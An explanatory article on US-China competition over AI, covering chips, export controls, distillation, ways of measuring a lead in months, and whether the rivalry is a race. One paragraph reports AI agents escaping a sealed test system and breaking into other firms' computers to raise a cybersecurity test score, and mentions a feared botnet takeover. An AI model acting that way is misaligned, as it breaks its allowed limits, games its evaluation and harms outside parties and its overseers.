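# Competition between the United States and China over AI, and whether one state's lead should be sped up or slowed

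## The United States, China and the speed of AI development

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence. Both governments treat the technology as a source of economic and military power, and each tracks the other's progress. Their rivalry complicates the separate question of how fast anyone should develop AI. People who want slower development point to accidents, misuse and the chance that nobody will be able to control the systems. The most common reply is that if one country slows down, the other will not, and the careful country will lose its lead (the time, usually months, by which one state's best AI is ahead of another's).

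Most published arguments come from Americans or are addressed to the American government. "One's own side" usually means the United States for that reason, though China faces the same choices.

### Models, chips and copies

The AI models discussed here are large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model gets good at producing text, code or images. Running the finished model for users is called inference. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time.

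In April 2026 the American company Anthropic gave selected partners a frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find flaws in software and chain them together without human help. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the competition with China. An attacker could use the same ability to break into systems, which is one reason governments care who gets such a model first.

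Compute is the computer chips and processing power that developers need to train and run models. Models have grown more capable with more compute for over a decade, and Anthropic attributes most of the past gains to this increase. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Kyle Chan (2026) put the combined planned 2026 spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend a little over $53 billion across three years.

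Few firms can make the best chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. A government with influence over these firms has considerable say over who gets advanced chips. Export controls are government limits on selling or renting advanced chips and chipmaking machines to another country. The United States has restricted sales of both to China, but Anthropic noted that, as of May 2026, the controls did not cover Chinese companies' remote use of American chips in data centers outside China. Chinese developers have coped by writing more efficient software, buying Chinese chips, renting American chips in data centers abroad and, in some cases, using smuggled chips.

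Distillation is another way around a shortage of compute. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains a weaker model on them until it copies some of the stronger model's abilities. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all accused Chinese developers of doing it to their models without permission, through networks of accounts that hide who is asking. Chan called these campaigns serious but told the committee that they do not fully explain China's progress, since Chinese researchers also publish real innovations.

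Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Users can reach a closed model only through its owner's service, so the owner can block a user or withdraw the model. Once people have copies of an open-weight model, nobody can recall it, and anyone with the right skills can remove its safeguards. Many of the top Chinese models are open-weight and most of the top American ones are closed, although Google, OpenAI and Nvidia have each released some open ones. This may be changing. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Chinese companies seemed to be starting to keep their best models to themselves.

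Recursive self-improvement, a term from the debate over safety, is AI doing a growing share of the work of building the next, more capable AI. It ranges from a model that writes some of its developer's code to one that runs the whole research program. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of recursive self-improvement.

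Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend and people cannot stop or correct them. Nothing on that scale has happened, but a smaller incident in 2026 changed the tone of the discussion. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a sealed test system, got online and broken into the computers of at least two other firms, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. They did it to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The damage was slight, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

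### Governments, laboratories and chipmakers

The US government writes the export controls and, under President Donald Trump, promotes American AI abroad. In September 2026 it signed a voluntary safety accord with six AI companies, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The Chinese government, run by the Communist Party under Xi Jinping, pays for much of the country's effort to make its own chips and pushes industry and public services to adopt AI. Observers disagree about its goals. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI as a tool to improve manufacturing, medicine and other sectors, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Anthropic described the party as highly motivated to make China the leading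 AI power.

People in the field call the companies that train frontier models laboratories, or labs. The main American ones are these:

- Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and which Dario Amodei leads.
- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, under Sam Altman.
- Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, which makes Gemini and which Demis Hassabis heads.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook, whose Llama models were once the standard choice among open-weight models.

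Three Chinese labs are mentioned most often. DeepSeek, a start-up, has a reputation for getting strong results from modest compute. Moonshot AI, another start-up, makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, the online retail and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models, which have become more popular with developers than Llama.

Nvidia held at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023. By 2025, Chinese suppliers had nearly 41%, and about half of their sales came from Huawei, a telecommunications company that designs the Ascend line of AI chips. These figures come from Chan's testimony, according to which Chinese chips remain well behind Nvidia's when compared one to one. Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling to China, and Amodei and Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, were on opposite sides over China and open models throughout 2026, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *AI*, a newsletter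 essay.

### Chronology

- July 2017: China's government publishes its New Generation AI Development Plan, with the aim of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030.
- October 2022: The Biden administration restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China.
- March 2023: An open letter, which tens of thousands of people go on to sign, asks all labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.
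- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight model close to the best American ones, and alarms American investors and AI companies.
- July 2025: The Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan, which includes a program to export American AI technology.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing and endorse a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", in the wording that Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) takes from the White House.
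- July 2026: More than 1,200 employees of American AI labs publish "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the means of slowing AI down, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.
- September 2026: Amodei calls for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Later that month Trump and Xi, meeting in Washington, set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).
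- November 2026: Trump and Xi meet again, in Shenzhen, and by the Chinese account pledge more cooperation on AI, as China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) relates. The dispute over chips remains open.

American documents on the last two meetings use the term "super intelligence", or SI, because Trump prefers it to "artificial intelligence". The new dialogue is officially called the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, but the name does not limit its subject to machines far cleverer than people.

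The 2023 letter demanded an immediate pause, but the blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the 2026 letter asked for preparations, so that governments and companies could slow development together later if they had to. The signatories had changed too, and by early August they included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Amodei himself (Willison, 2026). Amodei still thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. In the September essay he compared studying those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

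### Four options

A state that worries about a rival's AI can try to change the speed of its own AI development, the rival's, or both. Most of the debate is about four policies.

The first approach is to speed up one's own side. Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, argue that the United States should try to increase its lead over China unless safety concerns about AI become overwhelming. A government can do this by approving power lines and data centers faster, paying for research or removing rules that delay companies. Electricity matters because American data centers are running short of it, while China, according to Chan, added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025.

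A state can also widen its lead by slowing its rival, a policy called denial. In *2028*, Anthropic argues that the US government should do this by tightening the chip controls, acting against smuggling and the renting of chips abroad, and deterring distillation. China also has ways to slow the United States. It banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals important to electronics and weapons makers, then suspended the ban during a trade truce.

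The third option is for a state to slow its own side. The current form of this is pacing, which means limiting how fast capabilities grow so that safety work keeps up, without stopping development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would require frontier developers to carry out risk assessments, testing and audits. It would also place outside evaluators inside the companies and set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic already applies a version of that limit to itself. The law would bind labs under American jurisdiction but not Chinese ones, although Amodei also wants an understanding with China.

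The last option is to slow both sides, by agreement or under threat. "Pacing the Frontier" takes this approach, asking for an "international effort" and explaining that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. In June 2026, Anthropic had similarly urged the leading labs to consider a globally coordinated slowdown or temporary pause, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026).

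Few people hold only one of these positions. One-sided acceleration combines the first option with the second by speeding up one state's AI while keeping its rival from speeding up too. Chan favors a mild version. He would keep the export controls but put most of the effort into American energy supply, open-weight models and basic research, and he would also talk to China about safety. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) proposes denial as a bargaining tool. He argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI to get a mutual deal.

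Amodei combines three of the four. When Trump moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in January 2026, Amodei told an interviewer that it was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). Eight months later he set out his plan for pacing AI development. In the first two steps, companies in democratic countries would admit outside evaluators, then agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. In the third, the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its chip controls. He rejects a full stop or pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes that coordinated pacing is possible without the United States losing its lead.

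The September essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. The Chinese government called the plan a Cold War script, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

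## What a lead in AI is and how large it is now

Each of these policies is meant to protect a lead or shrink someone else's, so the definition of a lead matters. People who say a country leads in AI usually mean that it has the better model, but they may also mean that it has more chips, uses AI more widely at home, sells more of it abroad or has more of it in its armed forces. The United States is ahead on some of these measures and China on others. Even for the best models, estimates of the gap during 2026 ranged from about two months to about eight.

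### Several kinds of lead

Anthropic's *2028* paper divides the competition into four fronts:

- Intelligence, meaning which country builds the most capable models.
- Domestic adoption, or how well a country works AI into its businesses and public services.
- Global distribution, which covers whose chips, models and services the rest of the world runs on.
- Resilience, the ability to stay politically stable while AI changes the economy.

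Anthropic considers the intelligence of a country's models the most important part of a lead in AI, because it expects the best models to cause the largest shifts in power and to win customers. But it accepts that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster at home and selling them cheaply abroad.

Anthropic treats compute as something a country needs on every front and military use as a result of leading, so neither is a separate front. It reports that the Chinese army is already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Armies do not publish test scores, so outsiders have very little evidence for comparing their AI.

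Chan divided the competition differently in his testimony to Congress. He described China as running several races of its own, in efficient models, adoption, AI in physical machines, and self-sufficiency in chips. The Chinese company Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and Chan doubts that American firms can match that output, although he notes that Waymo and Tesla are widely seen as the leaders in self-driving cars. A country can lead in self-sufficiency by making all its own chips and still have worse ones than a rival that imports them.

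In 2025 the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on performance, cost, security and adoption and found DeepSeek behind on all four, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. But CAISI (2026) found that the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026, was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match on price and ability, on five of seven benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing models). A company that wants a model to answer customers' emails may care more about running costs than about who has the best model.

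Sales abroad are hard to compare because the two countries' companies distribute AI in different ways. Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but Chan told Congress that American companies earn far more, since they charge for access. Downloads are also weak evidence of use. But a company that gives its model away doesn't need enough chips to serve everyone who wants it. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* noted that open weights could spread Moonshot's Kimi K3 far beyond the company's own computers.

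### How analysts turn scores into months

To express a gap between models in months, an analyst finds the leader's first release that scored at least as high as the follower does today and counts the months since then.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap this way for December 3, 2026, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. The best publicly available closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, which is the source of the figure of about three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind by the same measure, so China led by nearly three months among open-weight models.

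The gap measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, and 93 days a month later, with the same two models compared. It was only 52 days if counted from October 23, when Moonshot began selling access to the model. Headlines written on the day of a release therefore report the gap near its smallest. On October 23, another Artificial Analysis index had Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55, above the best models of OpenAI and Google and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026).

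Raschka compared open-weight models with closed ones, which is slightly different from comparing China with the United States. The first comparison can stand in for the second as long as the best Chinese models are open-weight. If a Chinese company built a better model and kept it closed, the national gap would shrink but the open-weight gap would not.

The research group Epoch AI avoids the timing problem by averaging. For every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and calculated how long ago the closed frontier had reached that level. The average gap was four months, up from three for January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch AI's definition of reaching the same level is generous. Because scores are uncertain, it re-estimated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the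 older closed model in at least 5% of the samples. If the open-weight model's main estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the average gap rises to six months.

CAISI compares the countries directly, with a method from school testing called item response theory. Models are the students and benchmark tasks are the exam questions. From the whole grid of right and wrong answers, CAISI estimates how able each model is and how hard each task is. The chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

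p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model has an even chance on a task that exactly matches its ability. CAISI then stretches the ability scale so that every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A difference of 460 points works out at about fourteen times the odds, which means that on a task V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old, and CAISI put the lag at eight months.

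The amount of progress made in a month also varies. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April 2026, a rise of slightly more than one point a month. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), a rise of more than two points a month. If the scale has stayed the same, a three-month lag at the end of 2026 represents roughly the same difference in ability as a six-month lag did a year earlier. The gap could therefore fall from six months to three without China catching up in ability.

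### What the estimates leave out

Public comparisons leave out models that a lab has built but not released. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes one such model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, Mythos Preview scored 57%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both publicly available, scored 41% and 38%. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, scored 21%. A comparison of only public models would have understated the gap between GLM-5.2 and the best American model on this benchmark by nearly half. However, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on a set of hacking puzzles.

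Developers can also tune a model to the tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old, whereas CAISI found it was eight months behind. CAISI settled on its tests before seeing any results, and included some that developers could not have trained on. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On three public sets of competition mathematics problems, the two models were within three or four points of each other. Tuning may not be the only reason the gap was smaller in mathematics, because both models solved nearly all of the problems, which left little room for a gap to show. The research firm SemiAnalysis deals with tests becoming too easy by using a different set of benchmarks for each period and scoring every model relative to the best result of its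 time.

Private tests seem to produce larger gaps. *How far behind are open models?*, a 17-benchmark analysis done after January 2025, put open models eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones. It also found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. By Raschka's method, R1 was 130 days behind at its release, almost twice as far as Meta's Llama 3.1 had been six months earlier. The two analyses used different tests, and their disagreement is a good reason not to base an argument on small changes in the gap.

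A score is the same whether a company developed an ability itself or copied it from another model through distillation. If much of China's progress came from copying, the lag would partly measure how long copying takes, and a small lag would be poor evidence that Chinese companies could take the lead. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was much weaker at cyberattacks than the best American models. The columnist 佘 (2026) argued the other side in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. Moonshot credits Kimi K3's gains to its own changes to the model's design, and Kimi K3.1 Pro improved again after American labs had strengthened their defenses against copying. This is evidence that Chinese labs can do more than copy, but it doesn't show how much copying contributed, since a lab could keep using answers it had collected earlier.

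The size of the gap also depends on the skill. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, it beat the top American models in a ranking for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its headline on results like that. A week later, the British and American testing institutes published a joint preliminary assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so about 20 times. The institutes had run only a few tests, but differences this large are unlikely to be noise.

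The evidence is mixed on whether cyber skills lag further behind than general ability. CAISI found a shorter lag in cyber for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, which matched an American model from December 2025 in overall ability and one from February 2026 in cyber ability. Similarly, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the cyber lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The newsletter Import AI (2026) added that the lag was somewhat longer on extended simulated attacks than on narrow tasks. In October, however, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a longer lag than the four months that Epoch AI, his own organization, had found for general ability in May. Barry's leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out a week later, and in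 December AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it did about as well on three new simulated networks as that Anthropic model, released in June. AISI judged that the gap of four to seven months had broadly held.

The estimates below are in order of date. The September figure comes from a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

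| Published | Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, five fields | about 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight with closed models, general ability | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 with American models | about 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| July 2026 | AISI | Open-weight with closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
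| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight with closed models, visual reasoning | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Open-weight with closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Open-weight with closed models, general ability | about 3 months |
| December 2026 | AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models, cyber | broadly unchanged from July (4 to 7 months) |

Both December estimates include Kimi K3.1 Pro, but only the one for general ability shows a shorter lag than before. Part of that decrease may come from the change of method, since Raschka measured the gap on a single day and Epoch AI averaged it over five months. Three months probably also underestimates the American lead, because private tests have tended to show a wider gap than public ones, and American labs have held back strong models before. Chinese labs may have unreleased models too, but they have less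 compute to build them.

### The compute gap

One of Anthropic's two figures for compute comes from an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product roadmaps, which found that Huawei would make 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. This assumes that both companies deliver what they have planned. The figure covers chips made in a single year, not those a country already has. It also leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which affect how useful the chips are.

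Comparing Huawei with Nvidia also leaves out other chips that Chinese and American companies use. According to Chan, another Chinese chipmaker, Cambricon, planned to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026, compared with 750,000 of Huawei's latest model. Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips that they bought, smuggled or rented, while Google and Amazon design chips for themselves. Anthropic uses the percentages to argue that China cannot soon replace Nvidia's chips with its own. They are good evidence for that, but they exaggerate the difference in computing power available to the two countries' AI companies.

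Anthropic's other figure is that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The study behind it assumes that Washington further restricts Chinese access to American chips, so it describes the result of a policy that Anthropic supports and not the situation in 2026. (How well chip controls work is a separate question.)

A count of where chips have ended up is a more useful measure of the current lead. Bogaart and colleagues reported in November 2026 that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one. These shares are based on location, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia don't count toward China's share, and a data center in the United States counts toward the American share even if its customers are in Europe.

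The ratio can also be converted into a very rough estimate of time. New AI computing capacity has been doubling every nine months. If the American stock has grown at that pace, it reached China's current size a little over two years ago. That gap is far longer than any estimate of the gap between models, partly because Chinese labs get more out of each chip. Chan describes models that use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, and others that store their parameters as less precise numbers, which saves memory and processing but may reduce quality. Renting chips abroad and copying also help.

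Benchmarks also test a single copy of a model, so two countries with equally good models would get equal scores even if one could run seven times as many copies. A shortage of chips would limit how many offices, laboratories and army units could use the model at once, and how many experiments its developers could run while building the next one.

### A case where the definitions disagree

Suppose state A has the best model in the world and keeps it in a laboratory. State B's best model is six months older, but B runs it in most of its factories and ministries.

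A is six months ahead if a lead means having the best model, but an analyst working from public scores might well conclude that B was ahead, because A has released nothing. B leads in domestic use, and the share of work done with AI would be a better measure of that lead than months. B also has the advantage in sales abroad for now, since A can't sell a model it won't release. Either could be ahead in compute, because B needs a great many chips to run a model across a whole economy, but A may be using just as many for research.

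Whether an army benefits more from a better model or from wider use of an ordinary one depends on the task. B's army probably gains more from having an ordinary model everywhere when the task is supply planning or sorting through satellite pictures. But a few copies of A's model may be enough to find an unknown flaw in an enemy's network, and B might need six months to catch up.

If A stopped training new models for six months, an official who defines the lead as having the best model would see all of it disappear by the end of the pause. An official who defines it as use would see no loss, because A's factories weren't using the model anyway and could spend the six months installing it. The two can agree on every fact about both countries and still reach opposite conclusions. They can also disagree about proposals to speed up, because more money for training would extend A's lead in models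 but do little for factories that are waiting for electricity, trained staff or permission to use the model they already have.

The second official does have to consider recursive self-improvement, because A could be using the model in its laboratory to build a successor. If that works well, A's six-month lead could grow much larger before B's factories make much difference, and a pause would give up more than one would expect from the scores. If it works poorly, B has the more productive economy even though A has an impressive model.

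## Whether there is a race, and what the claim does to policy and opinion

An official who believes that the United States is racing China has a reason to prioritize building the best model over everything else, because a race rewards whoever arrives first. President Trump told reporters in July 2026, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period," according to GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, calls the idea of a race to an overwhelming AI advantage a "dangerous fiction". The two sides disagree about what China wants and what counts as a race.

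### What makes a competition a race

Two countries compete when both want something and whatever one gets leaves less for the other, as with customers, engineers or influence abroad. A competition does not have to end. German and Japanese carmakers, for example, have competed for decades without either side winning.

A race is a special kind of competition, with four requirements:

- Both sides are trying to reach the same goal.
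- The first to arrive gets a reward that the second does not.
- Each side knows, or thinks it knows, how hard the other is trying.
- There is a finishing point, after which going faster gains nothing.

The contest to land people on the Moon in the 1960s fits fairly well, although the Soviet Union kept its program secret.

In an arms race, each state builds up its weapons because the other is doing so. Such a race can go on for decades without a finishing point and leave both states less safe than when they started. Some of the competition over AI is like this. Chinese military strategists hope AI will help their forces overtake America's, according to Anthropic. The US Defense Department's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation by the AI policy publication Transformer.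 But four American companies planned to spend $650 billion on AI in 2026. Armies can use civilian models too, so the defense budget understates the military side of the competition, but an arms race still can't explain most of the companies' spending.

Anthropic wants the United States to stay well ahead, but its *2028* paper rejects the idea of a finish line. The company warns that the word "race" can suggest a point at which one side conclusively wins, and it expects an ongoing contest for advantage instead. However, its advice comes quite close to setting a finish line, because it wants Washington to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months before the opportunity passes. It thinks people will probably look back on 2026 as America's chance to break away.

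Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputed that deadline in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He pointed out that in January 2025 Amodei had expected AI smarter than almost all humans by 2026 or 2027, whereas the new paper expected transformative AI by 2028. Ding studies how technologies with many uses spread. Electricity took decades to change armies, mostly through communications, transport and supply. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, the next two years are not decisive. Ding accepts that recursive self-improvement could make AI different, but he doubts that organizations can adapt as fast as models improve. For a while, a small OpenAI team that had AI write all its code spent every Friday cleaning up bad output. Ding wrote this in May 2026, before the speed-up that Amodei dates to that summer, but faster progress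 in the laboratory doesn't by itself make armies or factories change faster.

American officials disagree about what would count as winning the race. Under President Biden, influential advisers thought it was reaching AGI. Trump's AI adviser Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, defined winning as having the world run on American technology. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* recounts that Mike Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, has asked whether the country is racing toward the wrong finish line.

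The reward for being first depends on what AI could do for its owner. Some American officials fear it could bring a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) quotes Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, who says nuclear security experts find this hard to believe. Even a smaller reward could be worth racing for, but a company that gives its best model away gives up much of the benefit of being first. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has told investors that he will probably keep giving the company's best model away, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*.

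Each country knows a lot about the models the other has released but much less about the other's intentions. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that it was a sales pitch, according to Transformer.

Observers can also make the opposite mistake and overlook relevant Chinese work. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported in September 2025 that its AI system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, and that it fed records of its AI agents' work directly into training. In February 2026 the start-up MiniMax claimed that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Qian points out in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that neither used the Chinese term for recursive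 self-improvement, so an analyst searching Chinese documents for that term would have missed both.

### What China wants from AI

In its 2017 plan, China set the goal of becoming the "world's primary AI innovation centre", as quoted in Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). China's wish to lead is clear enough, and American Affairs calls it beyond dispute. But a country can lead in AI without trying to be the first to build AGI, and specialists on China disagree about whether Beijing is trying to be first.

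The more common view is that Beijing mainly wants to spread AI throughout its economy. Its main AI policy, the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, promotes AI in manufacturing, science, public services and other fields. According to Transformer, the policy doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything). Sheehan told Thompson that Xi sees AI as helping a huge number of industries, whereas Americans fit every new development into a story about AGI. VandeHei (2026) adds in *Inside China's mind on AI* that Chinese officials want uses of AI that they can monitor and steer.

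Xi's public statements fit this view. In his July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. He wanted it used in old and new industries and kept under human control. The speech is weak evidence by itself, because a leader wouldn't announce a secret superintelligence program to foreign guests. But Transformer also found no concerted government move to centralize the country's compute, which a state-led AGI effort would need.

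The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that the Chinese government wants both wide adoption and AGI, and sees each as helping the other. Xi told scientists in 2018 to venture into uncharted areas of AI. In April 2025, after DeepSeek's success with R1, he told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". Local governments have been more explicit. The city of Beijing set up an institute for general AI in 2020 with support from the science ministry, and in 2023 it published measures for exploring new paths to AGI, including pooling compute.

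Some of Jamestown's evidence doesn't fully support its conclusion. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI, and Qian thinks readers could safely take it that way in the government's 2017 documents. Jamestown also counts the AI+ Initiative as support for AGI because the policy promotes AI agents, scientific models and companies organized around AI. By that standard, almost any government with an AI policy would count as pursuing AGI.

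China's latest Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, is better evidence. The government promises in it to "explore pathways" toward AGI and lists general-purpose large models separately, so the old ambiguity is mostly gone. Qian still calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" ("AGI-pilled" is slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything). The plan's executive summary leaves AGI out, and the state probably supports robots because the workforce is shrinking. But Qian also traces how scientists who want AGI have gained influence. One of them, Zheng Nanning, briefed the Politburo at the April 2025 session.

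The companies are more openly ambitious than the government. In leaked minutes of a meeting with investors, Liang called AGI DeepSeek's "main quest", and ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that the vast majority of the company's resources will go into it. Bloomberg had not verified the minutes when Fortune (2026) carried its story in July, but state-owned Yicai had also reported on them. According to people familiar with the matter, Liang suspended a second round of fundraising partly because the reports frustrated him, which is some evidence that the minutes are genuine. Moonshot also names AGI as a goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain and that superintelligence was the ultimate aim.

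Liang has the same goal as the American labs but does not seem to feel their urgency. He expects the United States to stay ahead in capability for now, while China makes AI cheap for the rest of the world. His researchers rarely work overtime and spend half their time on projects they choose themselves. The dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour meeting.

Other Chinese researchers mean something different by AGI. Many believe it will need a body, because a robot that acts in the physical world learns things that can't be learned from text. They expect this to take far longer than the months or few years that American executives talk about. Qian suspects they hold this theory partly because China has many robot factories and too few chips. But Liang considers models of the physical world irrelevant to AGI and expects advanced AI to solve robotics later.

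Spending is a useful check on what companies say. Alibaba's planned spending comes to about $18 billion a year, while the four American companies averaged about $160 billion each for 2026, roughly nine times as much. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reports that DeepSeek raised $7 billion in its first outside funding round, which closed in June 2026, and that the state's chip investment fund was due to take part. Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. A shortage of chips probably explains a good part of the difference, since Chinese executives say that compute is a main constraint, but the low Chinese figures could also mean that these companies don't care much about the frontier.

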